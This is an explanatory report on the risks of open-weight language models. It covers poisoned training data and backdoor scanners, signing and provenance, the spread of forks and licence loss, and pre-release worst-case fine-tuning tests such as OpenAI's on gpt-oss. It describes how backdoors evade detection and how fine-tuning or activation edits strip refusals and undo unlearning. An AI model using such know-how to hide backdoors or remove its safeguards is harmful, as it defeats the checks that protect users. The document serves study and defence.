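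Inspecting training data for poisoned examples has had poor results. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones and ran several automated filters. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples. The best scored 0.378 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of poisoned examples found with the share of flagged examples that were poisoned. *SAGE* (2026) cites a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned examples when the attacker had altered the content but left the label correct. That study used labelled data, so the figure may not apply to the ordinary text that language models learn from.

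Other methods search the finished model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that works because poisoned models tend to memorise some of the poisoned data and because they process triggers in a distinctive way. Microsoft, which developed the scanner, tested it on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports few false alarms. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that on a harder task, in which the trigger leads to insecure computer code, the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

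Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoored model of their own, so the scanner's first clue may sometimes be missing. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) found that earlier detectors were much worse at finding backdoors when a model had been trained on poisoned data either more or less intensively than in the benchmarks. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor if the attacker knows the usual tests. Microsoft itself recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

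### What a signature proves

Cryptographic signing lets a reviewer check who published a model. The publisher computes a short code from a file's contents and signs it with a private key. Anyone who downloads the file can repeat the calculation and check the result against the signature. *Sentry* (2025) describes how the software-signing system Sigstore can do this for models and datasets. A valid signature is not evidence that the model is safe, as the xz attack showed for software.

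Publishers often sign only some of a release, usually including the weights, and leave templates and configuration files that affect the model's behaviour unsigned. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) studies an attack that exploits this gap and finds that signing and checking the whole release prevents it.

Many people who run models on their own computers use a quantized copy instead of the developer's signed weights. The copy stores each weight with less precision to save memory, and a third party usually makes it. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that a dishonest third party can validly sign a tampered copy. To check the copy, a user has to repeat the quantization and get an identical file.

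Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for such copies, and found that 198 had model files they could assess. None recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the compression exactly, partly because GGUF has no field for the software environment that produced the file. By comparison, rebuilders can reproduce over 96% of Debian's packages. The GGUF result is due more to poor records than to any technical barrier. When Liu and Tsai worked out two missing details for four repositories, they reproduced seven of eight compressed files exactly on standard PC processors. One software setting made the results identical on all the machines they tested, with almost no loss of quality. Making compression reproducible is easier than finding backdoors.

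Developers can also list a model's components in a standard format, CycloneDX ML-BOM. The list's usefulness depends on what developers enter, and many disclose little. Choksi and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of Hugging Face in which 14% of models declared their training datasets and 31% specified a licence. Reviewers have to take even a complete list on trust because, according to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), there is no efficient way to tie a model cryptographically to its training data.

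Owners can also mark a model so that they can recognise its derivatives. A watermark is a pattern that the owner puts into the weights. To make a fingerprint, the owner trains the model to give a particular reply to a secret prompt. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) reports fingerprints that survive extensive fine-tuning. Such a fingerprint is technically a harmless backdoor. Microsoft says its scanner may miss triggers of this kind, and a reviewer who finds one still has to work out what it is for.

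For unmarked models, *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) offers a statistical test that needs only the models' outputs. It sends varied prompts to a model and its suspected parent and checks whether their answers agree more often than those of unrelated models would. Fine-tuning usually makes only limited changes to a model, so a derivative tends to resemble its parent. A reviewer who identifies the parent can look for its known faults, although the modifier may have added others. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) still lists provenance among the unsolved problems.

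### What outsiders can check when everything is public

A few projects publish far more than weights. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released the training code and data for its Pythia models. It also released checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals during training) and optimizer states (the extra records the training software needs to continue from a checkpoint). Choksi and colleagues class both Pythia and Ai2's OLMo as open, following examples from the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a definition of open-source AI.

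| What an outsider wants to check | Fully open project, such as Pythia | Weights-only release |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers to chosen prompts | Yes | Yes |
| Its activations and other internals | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the training data included a given text, such as the questions in a test | Yes, by searching the data | Only from indirect signs |
| When a behaviour appeared during training | Yes, by testing the checkpoints | No |
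| The effect of different training data | Yes, by resuming from a checkpoint | Only by fine-tuning the finished model |
| The developer's account of the training | Yes, by reading the code and repeating some or all of the training | No, beyond checking whether the model's behaviour fits the account |
| The absence of any hidden behaviour | No | No |

Souly and colleagues used this access for some of their experiments. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from its halfway point, following the original procedure but mixing in poisoned text. This let them study different mixtures without a full training run for each. Independent researchers could use the same records to check EleutherAI's claims.

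Repeating the whole training is harder. Small numerical differences between machines can lead to different weights, so an outsider may have to compare the two models' behaviour instead of their files. Cost is a larger obstacle, because Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters as the Pythia model in those experiments. Public data is also too large to read. The largest training set that Souly and colleagues used had 260 billion tokens, which would take a person about 1,650 years to read at 300 tokens a minute, day and night. Reviewers can search open data, but they need some idea of what to look for.

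### Do many eyes make open models safer?

The common argument that open-source software is safer because anyone can look for faults applies less clearly to models, where there is less to trace and it isn't obvious how many people are looking. The xz backdoor gives the argument some support for software, since an outsider could trace it through the source code.

Making a model available doesn't ensure that it is well reviewed. Choksi and colleagues collected data on 1,122,334 models on Hugging Face between May 2022 and December 2024. Only 94,997 of them, or 8.5%, had even one discussion comment or proposed change, though this count leaves out discussion on other sites such as GitHub and Reddit. Most models soon fell out of use, and only a few kept a lasting community. But less than 1% of the models account for the majority of downloads, so reviewers who concentrate on those cover much of what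 people obtain.

Most existing scrutiny comes from professional researchers. Haselhorst and colleagues at the University of Bonn used their method to look for political censorship in Qwen2.5 7B and DeepSeek 7B. Both models showed signs of unusual processing on sensitive political topics. For Qwen2.5, one measure gave a ranking score of 0.49, compared with 0.01 for a random order. These signs don't establish that anyone intended the behaviour. Anthropic's security team measured the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In their 2026 review, Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with allowing independent safety research on a model close to the frontier.

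None of these researchers needed a developer's permission, which is an advantage of open weights. Microsoft's scanner, for instance, can't examine a model available only through a company's API. It is harder to show that open models are safer overall. Much of this research tests methods on faults the researchers planted themselves, so it shows more about what reviewers could find than about which faults released models contain. Access to the weights also lets people remove safeguards.

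Outside review also helps open-source software because reviewers can contribute corrections to the original project as well as find faults. Model developers can't merge an outsider's weights as easily as a few lines of code, and Choksi and colleagues observe that developers typically release models as finished products and rarely update them. A reviewer who finds a hidden behaviour can report it and hope that the developer trains it out of the next model, or can publish a corrected copy.

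## What power does the right to fork a model give?

Anyone who has a model's weights can change them and publish the result without asking the developer. Valkey's founders had the same freedom when they forked Redis, but they also had its source code. Someone who forks a model usually has only the weights, without the training data or computing power that produced them.

### Which derivatives are forks?

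In software, a copy becomes a fork when other people start maintaining it. People make derivatives of models in several ways, some of which have little to do with forking.

| Derivative | How someone makes it | Nearest equivalent in software | Is it a fork? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | Trains existing weights further on new data | A modified version of a program | Yes, if someone keeps maintaining it |
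| Merge | Combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging | Joining two branches of one project | Yes, on the same condition |
| Compressed version | Stores the weights with less precision, or removes some | A repackaged copy | Usually not, since the aim is to keep the behaviour the same |
| Distilled copy | Trains a new, usually smaller model to imitate a larger one | A new program written to behave like an old one | No, because it has its own weights |
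| Version with safeguards removed | Fine-tunes or edits the weights so that the model stops refusing | A modified version without a security check | Yes, if maintained, and it deliberately reverses an upstream decision |

Distillation doesn't depend on the right to fork. A developer can distill its own model, as Meta did when it made the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer from Muse, according to Hugging Face (2026), but an outsider can also train a model on answers collected from a closed one. OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

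Compressed versions are rarely forks, but they account for much of what people download. Longpre and colleagues found that over 22% of recent Hugging Face downloads came from three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models. One of them, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16.4%, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek.

### What happens within a family of models

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, using the links to parent models that developers record there. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 derivatives. Of these, 13 compressed versions and five fine-tunes came directly from IBM's model. The other 128 all descend from two of those fine-tunes.

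Most model families are shallow, though some are nearly 40 generations deep. Of the 191,072 fine-tunes with a recorded parent that Laufer and colleagues counted, about 21% also had a grandparent and under 6% had a great-grandparent, so few people build on a fine-tune of a fine-tune.

Derivatives also tend to change in the same direction. The descriptions of two fine-tunes of one model resemble each other more than either resembles the parent's. Derivatives typically list fewer languages than the parent, often only English. A parent's model card, the page that describes the model, is on average about twice as long as a derivative's, and about 30% of derivatives have cards with phrases that indicate automatic generation.

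Laufer and colleagues examined 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found that the licence differed in 15% of them. About 84% of those changes fit a single ordering, which runs broadly from commercial or restrictive licences to more permissive ones. For example, Google's Gemma licence prohibits certain uses and requires anyone who distributes a derivative to pass on the same terms. Modifiers most often replaced it with Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such provisions. Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs developers' fear of legal action. Carelessness could also explain some of the changes, since a modifier can choose a familiar licence from a menu without reading the original.

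Records of models' origins and licences are incomplete. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 29.6% of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face named a base model. Some of the others are derivatives whose makers didn't record the parent, though many may be original models. Of 6,664 models examined more closely, 93.4% had no licence file, although a model's page can name a licence without including the text.

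### How quickly use restrictions disappear

Some developers publish weights under licences that forbid uses such as surveillance or making malware. Xu, Ye and colleagues measured how long these restrictions remain visible as others modify the models (*A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, 2026).

They collected information on 2,142,823 public repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025 and extracted 1,033,781 links between parent and child models. They found 1,916 models with a restrictive licence and no recorded parent, and these had 133,812 descendants within ten steps. A program classified licences by looking for prohibitions, named harms and references to known responsible-use licences. On 200 licence texts that a person and a language model had also classified, 96% of the licences the program marked as restrictive were in fact restrictive, and it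 found 91% of all the restrictive ones.

Xu and colleagues found that the share of descendants with a visible restriction fell by half every 1.31 steps, based on a curve that fitted their data closely. They followed only restrictive licences and counted missing information as a loss. Laufer and colleagues found that 85% of children have the same licence as their parents, but their pairs include many parents with permissive licences, which a modifier has little reason to change.

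Xu and colleagues also asked whether an outsider could tell from public records which restrictions apply to a model. They put each descendant into one of four groups:

- **Missing:** the model has no licence information that the method can classify.
- **Ambiguous:** the model has a licence, but an ancestor's is missing, or a merge combines parents with conflicting licences and too little evidence to reconcile them.
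- **Inconsistent:** the model has a permissive licence although an ancestor's terms should still apply.
- **Decidable:** the records are sufficient and consistent.

The share of models that an outsider can audit at a distance of h steps is D(h) = 1 − (M + A), where M is the share of models that are missing and A the share that are ambiguous. D(h) was 38% after one step, moved above and below 50% over the next three, and then fell to 26% at step six and 9% at step seven. Xu and colleagues define the "governance horizon" as the first step at which D(h) is 20% or less, so the horizon here is seven steps.

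That number is still seven at a 10% threshold, but it falls to six at 30% and to one at 40%, where most direct children already lack enough evidence. The scoring also makes a decline with depth likely, since one unlabelled ancestor makes every labelled descendant ambiguous. Few fine-tunes have even a great-grandparent, so the loss at the first step affects many more models than the drop at the seventh.

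Merged models sometimes have a permissive licence despite having a restrictive parent, though this is a smaller problem. Xu and colleagues examined 3,304 merges with at least one restrictive parent and found permissive licences on 6.6% of those whose parents' licences conflicted and 4.5% of those whose parents were all restrictive. The gap remained after they adjusted for differences such as the number of parents, but the two groups still differed in age, which might explain part of it.

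For comparison, Xu and colleagues followed packages on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, starting from those under the GPL, a licence that requires modified versions to keep the same terms. On a scale from 0 for permissive to 1 for the GPL, the average licence score fell from 1 to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three. They attribute the difference to PyPI's machine-readable records of which package uses which. But a package that uses another is not a modified copy of it, so the comparison doesn't show that software forks preserve restrictions better than model forks do.

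Xu and colleagues also simulated three rules that a platform could apply to models with missing licences. Two of them copied the licence from an ancestor. These left the horizon at seven steps when applied to half of the models, and only near-complete enforcement reliably extended it, because many families have no usable licence upstream. The third rule required every model to have a declared licence and assumed a restrictive one if no ancestor had any. At 75% enforcement, this rule extended the average horizon to 19.8 steps, though individual simulations ranged from eight to more than 30. Part of the gain comes from assuming a restrictive licence whether or not the original developer wanted one.

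The study covers one platform at one time, and it measures public evidence rather than legal duties, so a restriction may still bind someone who can't find it. But a developer who relies on licence terms to control forks can expect many direct derivatives to show no visible trace of those terms.

### What a community can continue alone

There are many derivatives because fine-tuning a model takes little compute, but few of them become independent projects because training a base model takes far more. *LLaMA* and *Llama 2*, both by Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Meta (2023), report the training time for the first two generations of Llama in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour). *QLoRA* describes how Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the largest original Llama into a chatbot called Guanaco between those two releases.

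| Model | Date | What the training produced | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 65B | February 2023 | A base model | 1,022,362 |
| Guanaco 65B | May 2023 | A fine-tune of Llama 65B | About 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | The next base model | 1,720,320 |

Fine-tuning Guanaco took one GPU a day. Training Llama 2 70B took about 72,000 times as much computing, which would have taken the same GPU 196 years. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, fine-tuning Guanaco would cost $48 and training Llama 2 70B $3.4 million. Meta's July 2024 model card for Llama 3.1 405B lists 30.84 million GPU-hours on a faster processor, or about $62 million at the same price. These figures cover only the main training runs, not staff, data, or failed experiments.

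Guanaco got 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on a narrow test of 80 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. Most of what it could do came from the million GPU-hours that Meta had already used to train the base model, and fine-tuning trained it to answer like a chatbot.

If the original developer stops publishing, a community can keep running the last model for as long as it has suitable machines. It can compress the weights for cheaper hardware, adapt them to a language or profession, correct particular behaviours and add some recent information. With more money, it can train the model on billions of new words. But it can't expect modest fine-tuning to make a 2023 model as good as a 2026 one, and it would still have to pay most of the cost of training a new base model. A group able to pay that cost could have started its own project without a fork.

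The right to fork a model gives much less power than the right to fork software. Companies that maintain private forks of software can still take new code from the original project without paying for its development. When a model's developer stops publishing, the supply of new abilities stops, and the community has to find another developer.

### Meta closes, then partly reopens

Llama should have been a strong candidate for a fork that could influence Meta. Its downloads passed one billion shortly before Llama 4 came out in April 2025, according to NDTV's *Meta Launches Llama 4* (2025). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company's goal was to build the world's leading AI and open-source it. By August 2026 Meta's models had roughly 58,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, according to a comparison with Qwen that Constellation Research quoted.

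Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* treats derivative models almost as extensions of Meta's brand. It requires anyone who distributes a model built with Llama to put "Llama" at the start of its name, whereas software forks normally have to give up the original name.

In April 2026 Meta released its next model, Muse Spark, without the weights. Only selected partners got API access, through a private preview, which Fortune (2026) described as more restrictive than the terms of rivals' paid models. Meta said it hoped to open later versions. The release worried developers who had built projects on Llama, according to *Life After Llama*. The programmer Osmani wrote that he understood the decision and hoped Meta would revisit it. Unlike the companies that forked Terraform, Llama's users couldn't produce the next version themselves, though they could keep using the existing models.

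Meta changed course in August, releasing Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, which has no naming rule like Llama's, and promising the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. On 15 October it published Muse Spark Open, a version of Muse Spark with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. It kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. TechCentral.ie reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons.

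Little evidence suggests that the possibility of a Llama fork caused the reversal. Zuckerberg publicly argues that a few companies should not control advanced AI, and Wang expects open models to dominate and wants the centre of their development to stay in the United States. Competition with Chinese developers is a more likely influence. Someone unhappy with Meta in 2026 could switch to Qwen or Kimi, whose developers were still publishing new base models. Like forking, switching lets users leave, but it is possible only while some other company is willing to publish.

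According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026), Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because others can fork an open-weight model, modifying it and running it on their own. This concern may be part of what Wang means by security. If so, the prospect of forks gives a model developer a reason to withhold its best models, whereas in software it mainly gives maintainers a reason to listen to users.

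### Sending improvements back upstream

A fork is less necessary if outsiders can improve the original. The computer scientist Colin Raffel proposed a way to do this in *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software* (2023). Contributors would send small updates instead of whole new models, and a project would test each update and merge the ones it accepted. Version numbers would tell users whether a new release still worked with their software. The proposal needed tools that hardly existed.

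Git, the program most software projects use to record changes, treats a large weights file as a single block, so altering part of a model means storing another full copy. *Git-Theta* (Kandpal, Lester, Raffel and colleagues, 2023) presents an extension that tracks each table of weights separately. It stores only the tables that changed, or a compact description of the change, such as an adapter. If two contributors alter the same table, the user can choose to keep one version or average them. The paper demonstrates the process on a model with 3 billion parameters. Git-Theta can show a reviewer which tables changed, but not how the changes affect the model's behavior.

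The simplest way to merge models is to average their weights. In *Model soups* (2022), Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues averaged several fine-tuned versions of one image-recognition model, adding a version only if it improved the average's accuracy on a set of test images. The merged model set a record on ImageNet, a standard benchmark, by classifying 90.94% of images correctly. The method depends on fine-tuning every version from the same starting model, so that their weights remain similar. Even then, contributions can cancel out. If one contributor raises a weight from 0.42 to 0.44 and another lowers it to 0.40, the average is 0.42 again. Averaging produces a result despite such conflicts, whereas conflicting edits to the same line of code stop a merge until someone resolves them.

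*ColD Fusion* (Don-Yehiya, Venezian and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to a project that accepts contributions. In each round, several contributors fine-tune the current model on their own data, and the project averages their versions to make the next round's starting model. In a test with 35 datasets, where one research team played all the contributors, the resulting model scored 2.33 points higher on average than RoBERTa, the small text model it started from.

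FlexOlmo, which Shi, Bhagia and colleagues at Ai2 and several universities introduced in 2025, combines separately trained modules in one model instead of averaging models. Each contributor starts from a shared public model and trains a module on private data that never leaves their own machines. The combined model sends each piece of text to the modules that seem most relevant. The project can later drop a module without retraining the rest, so a data owner can withdraw. The researchers tested models of up to 37 billion parameters, with 20 billion active at a time, on 31 tasks. The combined model did better than the individual ones and about 10% better than two other ways of combining them. The researchers used approximations of private datasets that they had assembled themselves, so the experiment didn't test whether real organisations would contribute.

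These methods make outside contributions technically possible for models much smaller than the largest of 2026. They also increase the need for review, because a stranger's module or fine-tune may contain a backdoor, which a project that merges it would pass on to every user. Longpre and colleagues found that merged models fell from 3.8% of downloads in 2023 to 1.3% in 2025. Developers also have to want the help, and companies that publish finished models mostly haven't asked for it.

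### Forks that correct and forks that remove safeguards

The case for forking is clearest when a model's developer has made a choice that users reject. DeepSeek-R1 refuses some questions on subjects politically sensitive in China, or answers with the government's position. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a modified version, R1 1776. Its staff had identified about 300 such subjects, collected 40,000 prompts in several languages, and trained the model further on factual answers. Perplexity reported that, in its own tests, the modified model answered these questions and reasoned as well as the original.

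Perplexity didn't need DeepSeek's agreement or a new base model to correct the censorship, and it published the weights, so others could check the result. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) examined a 70-billion-parameter version and found that it no longer showed the censorship, but that some refusals in line with the Chinese government's position returned in a compressed copy. A correction can therefore be partly lost when a third party repackages the model, and many people get models this way.

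After Perplexity released R1 1776, DeepSeek could still train its next model as it liked, and anyone who wanted the same correction in that model would have to repeat the work. Perplexity also decided for itself which answers were factual. But users could compare the two versions and choose between them, which they couldn't have done with a closed model.

The right to fork also lets people undo the original developer's safety decisions. Models learn in training to refuse to discuss a political event or to help with a weapon, and further training can weaken either refusal. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* concludes that neither existing regulation nor existing safeguards can contain the resulting risks. Some people have legitimate reasons to remove safeguards, which also block security researchers and other professionals, as Hugging Face's staff found in July 2026.

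The two kinds of fork differ in how many people have to use them before they matter. R1 1776 helps only those who choose it over the original, whereas a model without safeguards could do serious harm with a single capable user. Popularity is therefore a poor guide to which forks are dangerous. A licence can permit corrections and forbid harmful uses, but it is often no longer visible after one or two further forks. A developer that wants to know what harmful forks could do has to train a harmful version itself before publishing the model.

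## What release criteria exist for open weights, and have they held back a release?

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in 2025, it trained harmful versions of the model to measure what an attacker could do with the weights. Gpt-oss was OpenAI's first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. A developer can base its release criteria on this kind of test, on how hard the safeguards are to remove, or on how much the release adds to what people can already get.

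### What a criterion can measure

- **Dangerous ability after worst-case fine-tuning** is the most harmful help that a skilled attacker could get from a model by training it further. Testers estimate it by doing the attacker's work themselves before release.
- **Durability of safeguards** is the effort an attacker needs to remove a model's safety training or to restore knowledge that the developer kept out. Testers can count the training examples, training steps or money that this takes.
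- **Marginal risk** is the extra risk from the release. Testers estimate it by giving the same tasks to models that are already available.

A model can pass one of these measures and fail another. Suppose a model gives expert help with hacking once someone removes its safeguards, which takes an afternoon. It fails on ability and durability, but it passes on marginal risk if a rival published an equally capable model last month. A much weaker model with the same flimsy safeguards would also fail on durability, though nobody could do much harm with it. A developer that picks its criterion after seeing the results can therefore often find one that the model passes.

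### What OpenAI tested before publishing gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test that OpenAI ran. The researchers imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train gpt-oss further but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They took a nearly finished copy of the larger gpt-oss model and trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores. OpenAI uses the same methods to train its own reasoning models.

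The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Afterwards it refused almost none of them and did about as well as before on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

For biology, OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to search the web while it reasoned. The training material included public biology questions, in-house biology data, and laboratory protocols into which OpenAI's o3 model had inserted errors for gpt-oss to find. OpenAI added the protocols because early versions were furthest behind human experts at finding such errors.

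For cybersecurity, the researchers used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program to retrieve hidden text. The model could use a command line and a web browser, but they blocked websites with published solutions. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

They then compared the results with o3 and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous abilities, a model is rated "High" in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, but had treated a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to approximate what someone might get from a closed model by evading its safeguards.

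| Test | Harmful gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how in biology | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published lab protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about the stages of making a biological threat | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Faults in unpublished lab protocols | Lower | Clearly above all three |
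| Four biology tests run with SecureBio | About equal | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web access |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Lower | Not compared |
| Five simulated networks | Equal, as no model succeeded without hints | Not compared |

The harmful model did better than human experts on the long answers but was worse than them at finding errors in protocols. Much of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Neither helped with hacking. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, and the trained version didn't use its browser in 74% of attempts. It mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching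 public code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they gave the open-weight comparison models no malicious training, so gpt-oss's lead over them is probably smaller than it appears. They also acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small and their software tools simple, so a patient attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did.

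Outsiders had a limited role. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran its tests together with OpenAI. The paper acknowledges feedback from SecureBio, the evaluation organisation METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang, but its main text doesn't report their advice. Anyone can now fine-tune and test gpt-oss, but they can't repeat OpenAI's exact procedure because the company withheld the harmful weights and described its methods only in general terms, to avoid helping attackers.

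OpenAI had already postponed the release in summer 2025, citing safety concerns. According to Wallace and colleagues, the test results contributed to its decision to release the weights in August. They say the final judgement also weighs threat scenarios and available safeguards. In a paper dated a few days before the release, the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, welcomed the testing as a possible precedent but pointed out that it was voluntary, with no common standard and no outside oversight.

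gpt-oss failed on durability, since the researchers trained away its refusals. It passed on capability, staying below the High threshold even after malicious training. It passed less clearly on marginal risk, because the researchers found a small gain over other open models in biology and judged it acceptable. If OpenAI had required durable safeguards, it couldn't have published the model.

Thinking Machines, which published its first open-weight model, Inkling, in July 2026, used a narrower test but broader outside review. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports training versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then testing them on weapons and hacking. It describes no further training in those subjects, so the test shows what the models can do without refusals but gives less evidence of the capabilities a determined team could add with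 such training.

Thinking Machines also gave four outside organisations early access before the release. Scale AI tested for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for deception and sabotage. Thinking Machines reports that none of them found abilities that would meaningfully raise real-world risk above that of existing open models.

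### Can safeguards survive further training?

Safety training applied to a finished model is easy to undo. Tse and colleagues, in the joint framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai, review studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples was enough to undo it. An attacker can have the model itself generate these examples. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model on harmless data. The damage may be greater for bigger models, because the gap in dangerous ability between a model with safeguards and the same model without them widens with scale.

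Developers have tried to make models forget dangerous knowledge through a technique called unlearning, but it seems to hide the knowledge more than remove it. Researchers have broken leading methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples, or by editing particular directions in the model's internal activations. Tse and colleagues warn that tests can also make such defences look stronger to reviewers than they are.

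Filtering the training data has had better results. If a model never learns something, an attacker can't reactivate it with a few steps of fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on filtered text resisted malicious fine-tuning far better than models given safeguards after training, with no loss on unrelated tasks. However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information from its prompt or a search tool. Researchers also don't yet know which texts give a model which abilities.

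OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. It had filtered the training text for hazardous content and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, and did the same with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. The two then did about equally well in biology. Halving a dataset is much milder than removing every dangerous document, so this result doesn't contradict the studies of full filtering. Wallace and colleagues add that an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on the missing data.

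Filtering probably suits some dangers better than others. Thinking Machines suggests that much dangerous knowledge in biology consists of specific findings, such as protocols and reagents, which a model learns from specific documents. Hacking depends more on general programming skill, which a developer can't remove without ruining the model for most of its users. Thinking Machines calls the idea unproven and concedes that a capable model might work out what the developer filtered out.

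### Lower thresholds for open models

The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai is the most detailed attempt to fit these measures into a release procedure. Tse and colleagues judge a model on four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment** covers where and under what controls people will run the model. For open weights that could be almost any setting, with no supervision.
- **Threat source** covers who or what could cause harm. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and well-resourced groups with means comparable to the developer's.
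- **Enabling capability** covers the abilities that make a harmful act possible, especially those without which it would fail. Tse and colleagues want developers to judge the most that a well-resourced group could extract by fine-tuning.
- **Societal resilience** covers how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for instance through better cyber defences or checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

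The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much risk a society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when its risk exceeds that amount, so the same model could be acceptable one year and unacceptable another.

Tse and colleagues want the threshold for open weights to be lower than for a closed model, whose provider keeps controls that reduce some of the risk. An open release also exposes the model to every kind of attacker at once.

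Tse and colleagues give no numbers, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose a company accepts a closed model up to a score of 60 on some test of dangerous ability. For an open model, it lowers that limit by 10 points because fine-tuning could raise the score by that much, and by another 5 because it can't monitor users or withdraw the weights. It should then publish only models that score below 45 before others fine-tune them.

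If the company has already run a worst-case fine-tuning test, the result already includes the 10 points, so the right limit is 55. Applying the limit of 45 would count the same danger twice. A company therefore has to specify which version of the model its threshold applies to. Tse and colleagues also say the threshold could rise over time if outside researchers find and report dangers quickly.

The assessment puts a model into one of three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards or fine-tunes the model for harm, and the developer can publish the weights with documentation. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only if developers and hosting platforms take further measures, and the developer expands access in stages or limits it to vetted users. In the red zone, the model crosses a "red line" for a danger such as cyberattacks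 or biological weapons, and the developer suspends or postpones the release. The red lines come from a separate framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

### Who decides when access widens

Staged access is a large part of two other proposals. In *Beyond the binary*, the Centre for Future Generations wants openness to increase with demonstrated safety. Most models could remain open to everyone. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download the weights, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank restrict access to patient data. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, an isolated system that does not give them the weights. The think tank's later article, *Can open-weight models ever be safe*, adds that more advanced systems would face stricter conditions.

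Thinking Machines proposes a similar sequence. Selected users would get remote access first, then the general public would get monitored access, and the weights would be released last if the evidence supports it. Before that last step, outsiders could fine-tune a model on their own data using the company's servers, where the company could still watch for misuse and cut off access. Thinking Machines sells such a service, called Tinker, so its proposal also suits its business.

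The main disagreement is over who sets the conditions. The Centre for Future Generations wants national AI safety institutes to set them, working with specialists in fields such as biosecurity, and hopes formal international standards will follow. Thinking Machines makes the decision itself, choosing at each step the most open option it thinks the evidence supports. It calls its post a high-level framework and says it hasn't yet settled what evidence should move a model to the next stage. The Centre's approach has a similar gap because it leaves the institutes to define the thresholds.

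The Centre for Future Generations also raises the possibility that some future models will be too dangerous for any tier of open release. Thinking Machines doesn't discuss this, and instead emphasises that a model can become safe to publish after defenders have had time to prepare.

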